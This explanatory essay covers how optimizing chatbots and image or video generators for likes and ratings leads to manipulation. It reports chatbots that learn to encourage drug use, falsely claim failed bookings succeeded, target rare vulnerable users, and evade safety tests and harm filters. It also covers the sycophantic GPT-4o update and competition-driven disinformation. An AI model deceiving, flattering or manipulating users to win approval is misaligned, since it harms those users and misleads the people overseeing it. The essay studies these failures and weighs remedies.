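A generative model has more ways than a feed to raise engagement without helping anyone, because it can produce something new to get a reaction, while a feed can only select from existing posts. The clearest experiments on this use only text.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The training method uses individual positive and negative ratings, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see.

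Within a few rounds of training, the chatbots learned to encourage the drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In a variation of the first setting, where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from hints in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. The chatbot did no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter people and agree with them).

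The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward them. But it does show that a model can learn during training to identify such users even if they are rare, and that an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the particular person rating it.

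In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

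The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part", so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI had also run an A/B test before the launch, and users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Random assignment removes most confounders from an A/B test, so the test was a fairly clean measurement of approval, but it still supported the wrong decision.

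In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who each chose between two posts, and the researchers trained each model on the posts that most of the audience preferred. Their more elaborate method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each post.

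With this method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, the 188.6% increase given in the paper's summary. If each of the 1,024 test articles got one post, that is a rise from about 17 posts to about 49.

Llama also became more popular, winning 52.4% of the time, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Competing for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful. Both models encouraged harmful behaviour more often after training, but only by about three or four posts per thousand.

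El and Zou also checked one of their results with real people, on a task where the models wrote sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), although the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product had risen from 2.28% to 2.60%.

### What carries over to pictures

The incentive should be the same for images. If misleading pictures get more likes, a generator trained on likes will learn to make them. The generator trained on company tweets learned to produce more persuasive images, but that study didn't test how the images affected viewers.

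Targeting individuals is harder for image generators than for chatbots, at least for the systems described so far. A chatbot learns about a person during the conversation, while most image generators receive only a prompt. A generator inside a personalized feed could target people if the platform also gave it their viewing history. It could then learn a person's weaknesses, and its reward would come from that same person.

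Misleading pictures can get high engagement on Facebook. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) covers 125 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The images included log cabins, children and wood carvings. Many had captions like "Made it with my own hands", although neither the person nor the carving existed. Viewers often congratulated the supposed artist.

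One picture of a kitchen got 40 million views and 1.9 million engagements and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in one quarter of 2023. A picture of Jesus as a crab, captioned "Made it with my own hands!", got 209,000 engagements. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that Facebook's ranking contributed to these numbers by promoting whatever was likely to get a reaction. Between mid-2021 and the third quarter of 2023, recommended posts from sources users didn't follow rose from 8% to 24% of feed views. The researchers started seeing more AI-generated pictures in their own feeds after clicking on some.

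The people running these Pages wanted money or attention. Some sent viewers to websites full of advertisements. Others offered products that didn't exist or asked for personal details, and a few posted from stolen Pages. One had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. After the Page's name changed, it gained more than 300,000 followers in a week.

A sincere like on an AI-generated picture may still be a bad guide to what the viewer wants. Someone who praises a child's painting presumably wants to encourage a real child. A reward model trained on such likes would learn to score pictures of children with paintings highly, and the data would not show that viewers had mistaken the child for a real one. A generated picture of a kitchen is less of a problem, because someone looking for decorating ideas may not care whether the kitchen exists.

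### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of short AI-generated videos, inside its Meta AI app. Kumari (2026), in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*, reported that Meta was testing a standalone version and said engagement had grown, but gave no usage numbers.

Meta began testing the standalone app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Meta also said that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. The article points out that this is a little misleading, because people had no simple way to make AI videos in the Meta AI app until Vibes arrived.

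OpenAI released a similar app, Sora, in the same month as Vibes. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes this to the computing power it required, although the headline points to compulsive scrolling. OpenAI's chief executive had said that he got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday, which would count as a success on a platform that measured session length.

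Generated videos are also common in ordinary feeds. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reported that in a study of 10,742 TikTok videos, the video-editing company Kapwing classed 59% of what new accounts saw as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. The figure depends on what Kapwing counts as junk, and it is weak evidence about regular users, whose feeds reflect what they have watched before.

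Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, describes platforms that encourage people to use AI while trying to limit the resulting content. These reports measure how much generated material there is, or how much people engage with it, but not whether viewers enjoy it or later regret the time they spent on it.

### The case for likes

Engagement is still some evidence of what is good for people. Most people who upvote a picture of a sleepy kitten, for example, probably just like it. Politics aside, participants in Milli and colleagues' study wanted slightly more of what Twitter's algorithm chose. OpenAI calls users' ratings "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions mean happier users when users don't act on impulse and the pictures get better.

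Self-reports also have problems. Milli and colleagues' participants came from a site for paid online tasks, were younger than Twitter users overall and answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row. In the deactivation study, participants had to recall their mood over four weeks and knew what the experiment was about. People may also describe the person they would like to be, so someone who says they want more science videos may not enjoy them.

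Treating system 2 as the real user also involves a value judgement. Suppose someone plans to spend the evening studying and instead laughs at cat pictures for an hour. On reflection, they may think they wasted the hour, but it isn't obvious that this judgement should always override their enjoyment. If they feel this way every evening, there is more reason to give that judgement priority.

### Measured effects of remedies

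Some direct evidence supports ranking by survey answers, which made the Twitter timeline less angry. Its main drawback, that readers saw more from their own side, may be fixable. The survey allowed only three answers, so many tweets had the same score, and the original version broke these ties at random. When Milli and colleagues used hostility towards political opponents to break ties, hostile content became much less prominent and the skew towards the reader's own side disappeared. This is a small example of a mixed objective, which ranks first by the user's wishes and then by a social goal.

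But nobody used the resulting timelines, so the study doesn't show whether people would have kept coming back to them. A platform also couldn't ask users about every post, so it would have to train a model on a small sample of answers to predict the rest. Those predictions would be another proxy that training could exploit.

When training combines several rewards, the result depends heavily on their weights. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on a developer's main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score is added with a weight of 0.25, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.925 to 0.825. At a weight of 0.75, the flattering answer does, 1.275 to 1.175. The flattering answer scores higher at any weight above 0.5, and a developer who doesn't test for flattery may not notice that the weight has crossed that threshold. OpenAI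 had no specific test for sycophancy before the April launch and promised to add one.

Williams and colleagues tried two other safeguards. One was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. A filter on an image generator could fail similarly, for example by removing obvious fakes but leaving pictures that mislead more subtly.

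Delayed ratings can capture people's regret about things they enjoyed at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account it published a few days later gives no results for this change.

Return visits are a delayed signal that is easier to collect, but the two-preference model suggests that they miss large losses of benefit to the user. The user of the very moreish feed gets a fifth of the original benefit and still comes back, because a benefit of 1 is better than none. The platform would see return visits fall only once the benefit had gone.

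Delayed feedback can also reward harm if users give it before the harm appears. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and then rated the chatbot more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The researchers also trained on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than shorter conversations did. They expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective.

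DiResta and Goldstein recommend that platforms label generated pictures and test which labels work. A label would at least let viewers know that a picture is generated when they decide whether to like it. During their research, Meta announced labels for the AI images it could detect, but the researchers found few labelled pictures. One had a "False information" label based on a fact-check by Congo Check. It had received more than a million engagements, and the researchers think it was probably checked because it was so popular.
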